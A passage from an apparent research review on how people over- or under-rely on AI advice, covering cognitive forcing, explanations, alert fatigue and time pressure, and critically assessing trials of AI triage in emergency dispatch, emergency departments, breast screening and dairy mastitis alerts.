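Later experiments give mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites one with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was again clearest among people who least enjoy thinking hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts for people writing with AI and found that the one that had them check the assumptions behind the AI's plan worked best.

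Another design shows only part of the AI's reasoning, so the person has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting short texts. People accepted fewer wrong answers with a partial explanation than with none, but *AI Watchdog* notes that showing the complete solution worked better.

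Professionals who answer first may hold on to their answer too firmly. For example, the radiologists in the previous section who read knee scans rarely gave up a wrong first answer for the AI's right one. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues call this self-anchoring in *Under what influence*. They calculated a score of 6.94, apparently from the same scans, which means the odds of wrongly keeping one's own answer were about seven times the odds of rightly switching to the AI's. The AI influenced doctors reading X-rays much more, so the order of steps alone does not determine how people respond.

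Recording a person's first answer makes the AI's influence visible. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and gave reasons for any change. When they changed a rating, some said they had overlooked something the AI flagged, and others said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Such a change deserves suspicion because the resident has become more confident without necessarily learning anything new about the image.

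### Advice that is hard to check

Romeo and Conti report that people are more likely to trust a tool too much when its output is hard to verify. Explanations, such as highlighting the part of an image that led to a diagnosis, are meant to help, but they can also make advice more persuasive without making it easier to check.

In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease explained a patient's condition. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their unaided accuracy as 73%. It rose to 75.9% with an ordinary model's predictions and to 77.4% when the predictions came with explanations, so the explanations offered at most a small benefit. Miliard's *JAMA research* reports that predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by more than 11 points, and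 that explanations did not prevent the drop.

In a 2026 experiment, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (*Unveiling the hidden layer*) had 200 online participants classify prices with AI advice and gave only some of them explanations. The explanations directly reduced how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also made people see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the result, and both perceptions were associated with more of these mistakes. The explanations did not comparably increase how often people corrected their own errors. The researchers measured the two perceptions but did not vary them independently, so the experiment does not firmly establish that they caused the mistakes.

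*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily improving their ability to tell right advice from wrong. It draws a parallel with chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many chatbots display. The effect depends on the user. In one experiment the paper describes, explanations increased automation bias among lay participants, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. *Who Does What?* cites a finding that explanations lead people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

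*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This suggests that designers should give people something they can quickly test. A heat map on an X-ray shows where the software found something but leaves the radiologist to judge what it is, whereas an earlier image of the same patient provides evidence for comparison. The earlier image helps only if the radiologist takes the extra time to look at it.

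### Not knowing when the tool is likely to be wrong

People could rely on a tool more selectively if they knew which of its answers were doubtful. Their own confidence is an unreliable guide. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists' confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when they had AI support, and that those who were more confident while using it also relied on it more.

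Displaying the tool's confidence is easy and adds little reading time. One of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary designs added a message giving the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever that confidence was low. The results did not differ significantly from those for an explanation alone on any of their measures. A confidence display can also mislead people if the percentages are wrong, and it doesn't help them catch errors that the tool makes with high confidence.

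A more general approach is to tell people how often the tool errs. Spichak (2024), in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, describes a 2023 hiring experiment with 93 participants. Those who learned about the system's error rates and built-in biases chose suitable candidates more often. Showing ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score also helped. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found in three experiments on medical decisions that warnings made people less likely to acquire the AI's biases.

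Warning people that an AI system is unreliable does not dependably stop them from following its wrong advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even when they knew the system was unreliable. A general warning also contains no information about the specific case. If people respond by rejecting more advice overall, they will also reject some correct advice.

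Practice with feedback could teach people where a tool fails, though the evidence in the previous section was inconclusive. The practice cases have to include the tool's errors. To build trust, researchers in the mammogram experiment started the radiologists on 10 cases in which the AI was always right. Training on only the tool's successes could unintentionally have the same effect.

Even after lengthy general training, people remain vulnerable to wrong AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, running OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, and about 70% did so. Those who received answers with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound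 answers. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether training reduced the effect of the errors.

The table of radiologists' results suggests that professional experience offers more protection. The more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* points out that less experienced staff may also have the most to gain from the AI's advice. Restricting a tool to senior staff would therefore lose some of its benefit.

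### Too many false alerts

People who receive mostly false alerts may start to ignore them all, which clinicians call alert fatigue. This can be a sensible use of limited time. Checking an alert is worthwhile only if:

positive predictive value × benefit of catching a real case > cost of checking

In the mastitis example from the first section, about 3% of alerts were correct. Checking every alert would therefore be worthwhile only if catching a sick cow were worth at least 32 times the cost of a check. If it is, ignoring the alerts is a costly mistake even though most of them are wrong.

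Alert fatigue is therefore partly a problem of the tool's settings, and telling people to pay attention will not fix those. The organisation can make each alert easier to check or raise the threshold for an alert. With a higher threshold, people get fewer false alerts and ignore fewer alerts, but more real cases go unflagged, which may lead to errors of omission. Forcing people to stop at every alert may also backfire. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing functions can worsen automation bias and contribute to alert fatigue among physicians.

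A more selective remedy is to withhold output that is likely to mislead. Spichak describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. The researchers then analysed how the AI made its errors and adjusted the model to give it fewer opportunities to mislead the clinicians, a strategy they called AI suppression. This may also remove some correct advice, and clinicians must then read those cases unaided.

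### Too little time

Time pressure can increase reliance on a tool, because accepting an answer is quicker than checking it. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by giving the pathologists 10 seconds for half of the images. They measured how far each person moved from their own estimate towards the AI's:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its answer. If someone first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the value is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it.

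People abandoned right answers for wrong ones equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 of 280 readings each. But their resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases in each group, this difference is only suggestive. A countdown also differs from the usual time pressure in a laboratory, which comes from a backlog of cases.

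An earlier paper on pathologists, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), offers a possible explanation. With plenty of time, pathologists relied more on AI advice that was close to their own first estimate. Under time pressure, they relied on the advice more, but this depended less on how close it was to their estimate, which suggests that they paid less attention to whether it matched their own view.

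Time pressure can also make people more likely to reject advice. *SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which physicians under mental strain were more likely to reject algorithmic advice to preserve their autonomy. A manager therefore cannot assume that a rushed department will tend to follow the tool.

The obvious remedy is to allow more time, but that uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save. The AI does offset some of the harm caused by haste. Under the time limit, pathologists' average error was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI, compared with 13.6 alone without a limit. An organisation that is short of time may therefore still be better off with the tool, though at greater risk when the tool is badly wrong. The ophthalmologists considered reducing anchoring by reviewing the case first, justifying the decision and considering the opposite conclusion, but each takes time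 that a busy clinic may not have.

### Rejecting an adviser that is usually right

Algorithm aversion often begins when people see an AI adviser make a mistake. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* reports that they may then turn to a human adviser even if the AI usually does better. People may also prefer a human source without having seen any error, as *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* found in an experiment on decision support for treating depression.

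People give too little weight to advice in general, so refusing an AI's advice is not necessarily algorithm aversion. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards someone else's, and another study in which they moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's. To establish aversion, researchers have to compare how people respond to identical advice from an AI and from a human. When Pearson and colleagues did so, volunteers followed wrong hints about equally often whether the hints were labelled as coming from an AI (17.9 of 40) or a human (16.7), a difference small enough to be chance. The same was true of right hints.

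The kind of work also matters. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues. The dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong advice, but generally preferred their own judgement. They were specialists assessing images in their own field, while the nurses were evaluating short primary care cases.

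*Advice from artificial intelligence* suggests borrowing remedies from research on human advice. In one such study, participants learned from observing others, which reduced their biases and made them take more advice. This training takes time, and if it only makes people more receptive, they will accept more wrong advice too. It suits a tool that is clearly better than its users, but could do as much harm as good if the tool is only about as accurate as they are.

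### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also be selective about which advice they follow. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments on this, with between 605 and 1,345 participants. Participants overrode algorithmic advice when other evidence contradicted it, but they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, a pattern the paper calls selective adherence.

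The third experiment, which tested Dutch civil servants, did not show the pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm to check childcare benefits led to discrimination. The scandal may have made officials more alert to such bias, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

Experts show a milder form of this selectivity when advice agrees with what they already think. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgement. Agreement between an expert and an AI is often a reasonable sign that both are right, but it is weaker evidence if they share a prejudice, for instance because the AI learned from similar experts' past decisions.

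Selective adherence can make a human check harmful even when the overall override rate looks acceptable. If officials reject unfavourable advice about one group and accept it about another, their decisions can be more discriminatory than the tool's output. Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice would not remove a stereotype that already shapes that judgement, but the record would let an organisation compare how often staff override the same kind of advice for different groups. The warnings that Vicente and Matute tested address bias in the AI, so they would not necessarily correct a person's own bias.

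### Feeling less responsible

Matschak and colleagues' experiment suggests that people may also over-rely on AI because they see it as sharing responsibility for the decision. In the hiring experiment that Spichak describes, information about the system's errors helped, but emphasising that participants were responsible for the final decision did not. An employer's reminder to staff that the decision is theirs, though quick, may therefore not reduce over-reliance.

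With 93 people divided among several groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Its participants also faced no real consequences for a bad choice, unlike a manager who has to work with the person they hired. The result is still plausible, because a reminder may motivate someone to check more carefully but gives them no new way to recognise a wrong answer. If it makes them more cautious, they may also reject good advice they would find hard to defend.

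### Professionals at work and volunteers online

The evidence for forced waits and advice on request comes mainly from Buçinca and colleagues' study of online workers choosing ingredients for unfamiliar meals. Matschak and colleagues' finding that explanations shift responsibility also comes from an online experiment. Participants in such studies have little at stake and usually lack relevant expertise, so professionals may benefit more or less than they did from the same design.

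Researchers have tested explanations, warnings and AI courses on clinicians, but with prepared cases that affected no patient. One of the newest trials, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), also uses prepared written cases. It tests information about a language model's usual accuracy, combined with colour-coded confidence signals, on physicians who receive deliberately flawed advice.

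Deciding before seeing the advice is the only remedy in this section that has been tested in routine work, in the Scottish screening trial. But no group of readers in that trial saw the AI's opinion first, so the trial cannot show how much the order mattered.

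## What has AI-supported triage achieved when staff keep the decision?

Triage means sorting patients or cases by how urgently they need attention. Several teams have studied AI support for triage in routine work with real patients, where staff could disagree with the tool. The table compares the main studies from three settings.

| Setting | What the tool did | What staff decided | What changed |
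|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls, Copenhagen, 2018–2019 | Showed an alert when a call suggested a cardiac arrest | Whether to send a full cardiac arrest response | No clear change in how many arrests dispatchers recognised or how quickly |
| Three US emergency departments, 2020–2023 | Recommended an urgency level for each patient | Which level to assign | More patients in low-urgency levels and shorter stays |
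| Breast screening, Sweden, 2021–2022, with two years of follow-up | Sent mammograms to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas | Whether to recall the woman | More cancers detected with less reading, and no clear change in cancers that surfaced between screenings |

### Cardiac arrests on emergency calls

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, a bystander can improve the chance of survival by starting cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) at once. The emergency dispatcher can explain how, but must first recognise the cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AI alerts helped dispatchers in Copenhagen recognise cardiac arrests between September 2018 and December 2019.

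The software analysed each conversation as it happened and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a set threshold, a randomisation program determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

The program randomised 5,242 calls, but the main analysis covers only 654. The trial compared how often dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests that a national registry later confirmed, and most of the other calls were false alerts. Blomberg and colleagues also excluded some real arrests, such as those where someone had begun CPR before calling.

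| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The differences in recognition (p = 0.15) and in CPR instructions could easily be due to chance. The alerts seem to have hardly affected what dispatchers did, since those who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it was issued, and those who did not see it took only two seconds longer.

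The trial had little room to show a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests. Even if dispatchers with alerts had obeyed every one, the gain would have been 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval from the counts runs from about 2 points worse with alerts to 7 points better. The alerts may therefore have helped a little, and even a small gain would matter because cardiac arrest is so deadly.

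The software had a sensitivity of 85.0% across all 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. The dispatchers' rate was much higher in the trial, probably partly because arrests that the software can recognise also tend to be easier for people to recognise. A tool's lead in overall sensitivity can therefore overstate how much its alerts will add, since staff would have caught many of those cases anyway.

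### Was it reasonable to ignore the alerts?

Only about 1 call in 150 concerned a cardiac arrest, so even with a specificity of 97.4%, just 17.8% of the software's alerts were right. When dispatchers themselves suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated that dispatchers in both groups would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests if they had followed every alert. They would also have sent 1,519 more full responses to patients who were not in cardiac arrest, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. The total number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%.

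By these counts, following the software's alerts would have changed 1,573 responses, and the software was right in 54 of those cases (3.4%). Dispatchers who had listened to the caller therefore had good reason to doubt an alert if it still seemed wrong to them.

An emergency service might still accept 28 extra responses to recognise one more arrest, depending on whether another patient then has to wait for the ambulance or the physician. A dispatcher in the middle of a call is poorly placed to judge that, but the service can weigh it in advance and set the threshold or the instructions accordingly.

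The instructions also left dispatchers with only two options, to do nothing or to send a full emergency response. A smaller step, such as asking the caller again whether the patient is breathing normally, might have made it worthwhile to act on an alert that is right one time in six, but the trial did not test this.

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given dispatchers more training to improve compliance. Training might help, but if it only makes dispatchers follow the alerts more often, they will also respond to more false ones. Blomberg and colleagues also recommended improving the software's specificity. At the same base rate, raising specificity to 99% would double the share of correct alerts to 36%.

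The result reflects the software and working conditions of 2018 and 2019. Because of server problems, the software processed only three quarters of the calls. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising cardiac arrests without them, which would have made the two groups more alike.

### Urgency levels in emergency departments

In an emergency department, a triage nurse assigns every patient an urgency level. American hospitals commonly use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Taylor and colleagues examined what happened when three departments in the northeastern United States introduced AI recommendations for this decision. They compared the 180 days before each department started using the tool with the 180 days after, covering about 175,000 visits.

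*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, 2026) describes how the tool predicts three risks from information that nurses routinely collect on arrival, such as age, vital signs, the main complaint and existing medical problems. The first risk is that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, the second is that they will need emergency surgery, and the third is that they will need admission. A high risk of either of the first two outcomes leads the tool to recommend level 1 or 2, and the risk of admission guides the choice among levels 3 to 5. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level with a short explanation in ordinary language and can assign a different level.

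After the tool was introduced, nurses assigned 35.4% of patients to the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%. The share in the middle level fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. This matters because low-urgency patients can often go to a fast track that does not need a bed, while patients in the middle level typically wait longest. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, Taylor and colleagues attributed 15.6 minutes of that reduction to the tool.

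Moving patients to less urgent levels is dangerous if some of them are seriously ill, but *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) reports that nurses became better at identifying patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care. The most urgent patients also reached critical care more than two hours sooner. However, the researchers did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so they could not establish whether better sorting led to better health. The British chest X-ray trial showed that faster handling doesn't guarantee better health.

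A before-and-after comparison also cannot fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes. The departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, which makes a single outside event a less likely explanation. But if a department started in April or May, the study would have compared its winter and spring with its summer and early autumn, when different illnesses are common. The period also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. Statistical adjustment can only remove the effects of differences that the researchers measured.

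In Levin's follow-up, the departments handled 9.6% more visits after introducing the tool, and revenue rose by $15.4 million. Levin assumes that shortening stays by 5%, the adjusted estimate, makes room for about 5% more visits, so the tool would account for only about half of the increase in visits. The estimated gain in operating margin ranges from $0.9 million to $12.6 million, depending on whether costs rise with every visit or stay mostly fixed. Levin works for the diagnostics company Danaher, so a replication by researchers without industry ties would be valuable.

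### Did agreeing with the tool make nurses better?

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the AI's recommendations. Nurses who often agreed generally did better than the AI alone, and those who rarely agreed always did worse. This comparison does not by itself show that nurses should agree more.

However, accurate nurses will agree more often with an accurate tool even if they never see its recommendations. Suppose there are two urgency levels and the tool picks the right one for 80% of patients. One nurse is right 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and neither sees the tool's recommendation before deciding. If their errors are independent of the tool's, the first nurse and the tool will agree on 74% of patients (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong). The second nurse and the tool will agree on only 56%, and this difference in agreement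 is a result of the nurses' accuracy, not a cause of it.

According to *What if AI ran ER triage?*, Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses who often agreed with the tool may simply have had greater clinical skill, which also helped them judge when to follow it. Comparing each nurse's decisions before and after the tool was introduced would be more informative. Better still, a hospital could randomly hide the recommendation for some patients, as the Copenhagen trial did with its alerts.

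The same comparison is only weak evidence that nurses working with the AI do better than the AI alone. One subgroup of nurses, identified by their behaviour, did better than the AI, but another did worse. A hospital has to run triage with all its nurses, so their average performance matters more than the result for one subgroup.

### Predicting admissions at Mount Sinai

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) directly compared nurses with software on a different question, whether a patient would be admitted. In September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses at six New York hospitals recorded their predictions. The researchers compared the nurses' predictions for 46,912 visits with those of a model trained on earlier visits. The aim, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More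 Timely, Effective Care*, was to identify likely admissions sooner. This could give a hospital more time to prepare a bed.

The nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time, and the model did so 85.4% of the time. The model also identified more of the patients who were later admitted (70.8% against 64.8%), and it was right more often when it predicted an admission (60.6% against 52.2%).

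Accuracy alone is a weak measure here, as it was for the mastitis alerts. The nurses' results imply that hospitals admitted about one patient in five, so predicting that no one would be admitted would be right about 80% of the time.

Adding the nurses' opinions did not improve the model. With a stricter threshold for predicting admission, the model alone was 86.7% accurate and a combined vote was 86.2%. But the vote was a crude way to use what nurses know. If the model and the nurse had one vote each, a majority required both to predict admission, so the nurse could never add an admission the model had missed. The nurses also answered only yes or no. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they were confident. A system that recorded nurses' confidence could give their opinions more weight in those cases.

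Most importantly, software did the combining. Nover and colleagues did not test the model in real time, so no nurse saw its predictions or had the chance to reconsider. Their study shows that the model had better information or used it better, but it does not show how nurses would have responded to its advice.

### The Istanbul study

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Over 23 days in October and November 2024, nurses at one Istanbul hospital triaged 18,000 adults. They used the AI tool Infermedica for a third of the patients, the Emergency Severity Index for another third, and the Manchester Triage System, a set of flowcharts common in Europe, for the rest. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with the AI tool than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95%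 confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). Complications were also less common (4.42% versus 10.25%), and the average wait was shorter (15 minutes versus 35).

These figures call for caution because Boğa describes the patients as randomised but also calls the study observational and warns that it cannot establish cause. The groups may also have differed from the start. Under the same definition, based on vital signs and symptoms, 20.0% of patients in the Manchester group were at "poor" risk, compared with 9.9% in the AI group. If random assignment had worked and staff had applied the definition consistently, these shares should have been similar. Boğa adjusted for vital signs and other differences, but adjustment may not fully correct an imbalance this large.

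The number of deaths also seems surprisingly high. For the confidence interval to be as narrow as reported, at least about 350 of the 12,000 patients in the two groups must have died, or roughly 3%. Yet the study excluded patients with unstable vital signs and those who needed immediate life-saving treatment, who are the most likely to die in an emergency department.

Other reported details are also inconsistent. Two physicians looked for triage errors in 300 charts from each group, but the results list 57, 130 and 162 errors out of 6,000 patients per group. The satisfaction results also list 6,000 patients per group, although only 12,800 of the 18,000 answered the survey. The ethics approval is dated June 2025, seven months after data collection ended. It describes the study as involving no direct intervention beyond standard care, but nurses had to use triage systems that differed from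 the hospital's usual three-colour one.

A short study at one hospital, with these inconsistencies, cannot support the claim that AI triage prevents more than half of deaths. Some benefit is still possible, since a tool that quickly suggests a category could well save time compared with working through flowcharts. Boğa notes that staff may also have worked with more enthusiasm while the system was new.

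Reviews suggest there is little solid evidence on how AI-supported triage affects patients' health. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* covers six studies from 2020 to 2025, which it describes as observational, cross-sectional or system development work. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, maps 40 studies, with searches up to April 2026, and describes the effect on clinical outcomes as poorly defined. It also finds that generative AI tends to rate patients as more urgent than they are. This lengthens the urgent queue, so the sickest people in it may wait longer, even though the higher rating can look safe for each patient.

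Accuracy tests leave out much of what triage nurses do. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, based on observation and interviews in three Danish departments, describes triage as something staff negotiate as circumstances change. If so, nurses may sometimes depart from a recommended level more because of conditions in the department than because they see the patient differently. A study that counted these departures as errors or corrections would misclassify them.

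### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists decided whom to recall.

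Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%. But detecting more cancers at screening does not by itself show that a method misses fewer dangerous ones. To measure that, researchers count interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive and which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening.

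Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results, after two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

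The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Lund University reports this as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93), which is accurate for the trial but does not prove that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and a difference of 11 cancers could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41).

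The trial established non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20. It was just below, at 1.18. This result is valuable because the radiologists did much less reading. Whether that saving would justify an increase of up to 20% is a value judgement, and another screening service might choose a smaller margin.

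The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These comparisons are descriptive (Gommers et al.), so they are encouraging but do not prove a reduction.

The increase in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031). Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening detected, with interval cancers counted as misses. Calculating back from the published figures, screening detected about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The gain therefore came mostly from detecting about 76 more cancers at screening, and only slightly from having 11 fewer interval cancers.

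Adding the two kinds together gives about 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Since the women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Some women in the control group probably have undetected cancers that the next screening may reveal, and earlier detection could have helped them. But some of the extra cancers found in the AI group may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Helpful and unnecessary detections both raise the measured sensitivity, and only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each.

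### What did the radiologists add?

The MASAI trial compared radiologists working with and without AI support. It had no group whose mammograms were assessed by AI alone, so it shows augmentation but cannot test for synergy or show what the radiologists added to the software.

The trial also tested the sorting and the marks together. The marks may explain most of the extra detections, while the sorting saved most of the work, but a service that adopted only one could not assume it would get the corresponding part of the benefit.

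Researchers could fill part of this gap without another trial. Two years of follow-up have shown which women had cancer, so if they kept the AI's original scores, researchers could calculate, at different thresholds, how many cancers the software would have detected and how many healthy women it would have recalled. The comparison would be imperfect because a small cancer that only the AI detects may stay hidden for more than two years and would then wrongly count as a false alarm.

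### How the output enters the work

The Swedish software saved reading time without relying on staff to accept its advice, because a low score automatically meant that one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two. In the American emergency departments, nurses had to choose a triage level for every patient anyway, and the recommendation appeared as they chose. In Copenhagen, a dispatcher could ignore an alert by carrying on with the call, while following it meant interrupting a conversation with someone in distress to send two vehicles.

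This may help explain why only the Copenhagen tool made so little difference, but there are other possible reasons. Radiologists have more time than dispatchers and can look at a marked area again. The studies also measured different things. The tools might have looked more alike if the Copenhagen researchers had counted minutes saved, or if the Swedish researchers had counted only how often radiologists changed their minds. A direct test would vary how the same tool's output reaches staff. For instance, some dispatch alerts could prompt one further question while others recommend a full response.

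Building the AI's output into the workflow reduces oversight, because a woman with a low score is assigned one radiologist instead of two before anyone has looked at her images.

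## How do farmers decide on AI alerts and advice?

A farmer who gets an alert about a cow can treat her, go and look at her, or do nothing, and often nobody else is there to notice. A triage nurse has to choose a level for every patient, but a farmer first has to decide whether the alert is worth taking time from other work to check.

### A cow that looks healthy may still fall ill

On the German dairy farms from the first section, staff often could not tell from one look at a cow whether an alert was right. In 2025, they examined each flagged cow and sampled her milk as soon as their routine allowed, and four days later Pries and colleagues asked whether she had fallen ill. Of the 102 alerts, 40 were correct (39.2%, 95% confidence interval 30.3% to 48.9%). The researchers had expected about 80% to be correct when they planned the study.

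Staff found 21 of the 40 cases at the first examination. The other 81 cows showed no clinical mastitis that day, but 19 of them developed it within four days. A farmer who looked once and dismissed every alert without visible mastitis would have been right about 62 of those 81 cows, but would have missed almost half of the 40 cases, including five of the eight severe ones. In severe cases, the whole animal is ill and may have a fever or stop eating.

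The farms reported an average of 14.7 treated cases of clinical mastitis per 100 cows a year, or about 0.16% of cows in any four days. So even after a first check found no mastitis, a cow with an alert was more than 100 times as likely as an average cow to develop it within four days. Examining all 81 cows once a day for four more days would have taken at most 324 examinations, or about 17 for each case found. The extra work would be modest in a milking parlour but large on a farm with a milking robot.

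### Treating cows without mastitis

The researchers left treatment to the farms. Staff treated all 40 cows that developed clinical mastitis and 39 of the 62 that did not.

| Treatment | Clinical mastitis within four days | No clinical mastitis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23 |
| Anti-inflammatory drug only | 6 | 32 |
| Antibiotic, with or without an anti-inflammatory drug | 34 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 62 |

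Giving a cow only an anti-inflammatory drug may have been reasonable even if she did not have mastitis, because the sensor reacts to body temperature and a cow can have a fever for many reasons. The seven antibiotic treatments are harder to justify. Pries and colleagues note that German guidelines allow treatment of an udder infection without visible signs during lactation only in special cases, which would have required a laboratory test.

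Still, most of the antibiotics went to cows that did have mastitis, and some of those treatments were probably unnecessary too. *E. coli* was the most common bacterium in udder quarters with non-severe mastitis, and Pries and colleagues cite research in which antibiotics did not help cows clear it. An alert doesn't identify the bacterium. A quick test before treatment, even when the alert is right, would therefore reduce antibiotic use more than cutting false alerts would.

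Treatment also makes it harder to say how many alerts were false, because it may have stopped some cows from developing visible mastitis. On the extreme assumption that it did so in all 39 treated cows, 79 of the 102 alerts (77%) would have been right. If only the seven antibiotic treatments prevented an illness, 46% would have been right. Pries and colleagues point out that successful early treatment should have left few severe cases, but severe cases were more common than in an earlier study.

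### Same sensor, different farms

The share of correct alerts ranged from 0% to 100% across farms. Some of this variation is chance, since each farm contributed only 3 to 23 alerts. A farm where all nine alerts were correct could still have a long-run rate of about 70%.

Chance and differences in mastitis rates don't seem to fully explain the variation between farms, though. Three farms reported almost the same yearly rate of treated mastitis, between 15 and 16 cases per 100 cows, but on one all 9 alerts were right, on another 11 of 23, and on the third only 1 of 17. Staff may have examined cows at different times after an alert or judged mild signs differently. Six of the nine farms used the California Mastitis Test, in which a reagent thickens milk that contains many immune cells. Others relied on the milk's acidity or electrical conductivity.

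The farms may also be unusual, because the sensor's maker, smaXtec, supplied the contacts for eight of them. Farmers reported most of the alerts, so some may be missing from the count. A farmer with this system would learn less from the study's average than from a simple log of each alert, the first check and the cow's condition four days later.

### Milking robots that list too many cows

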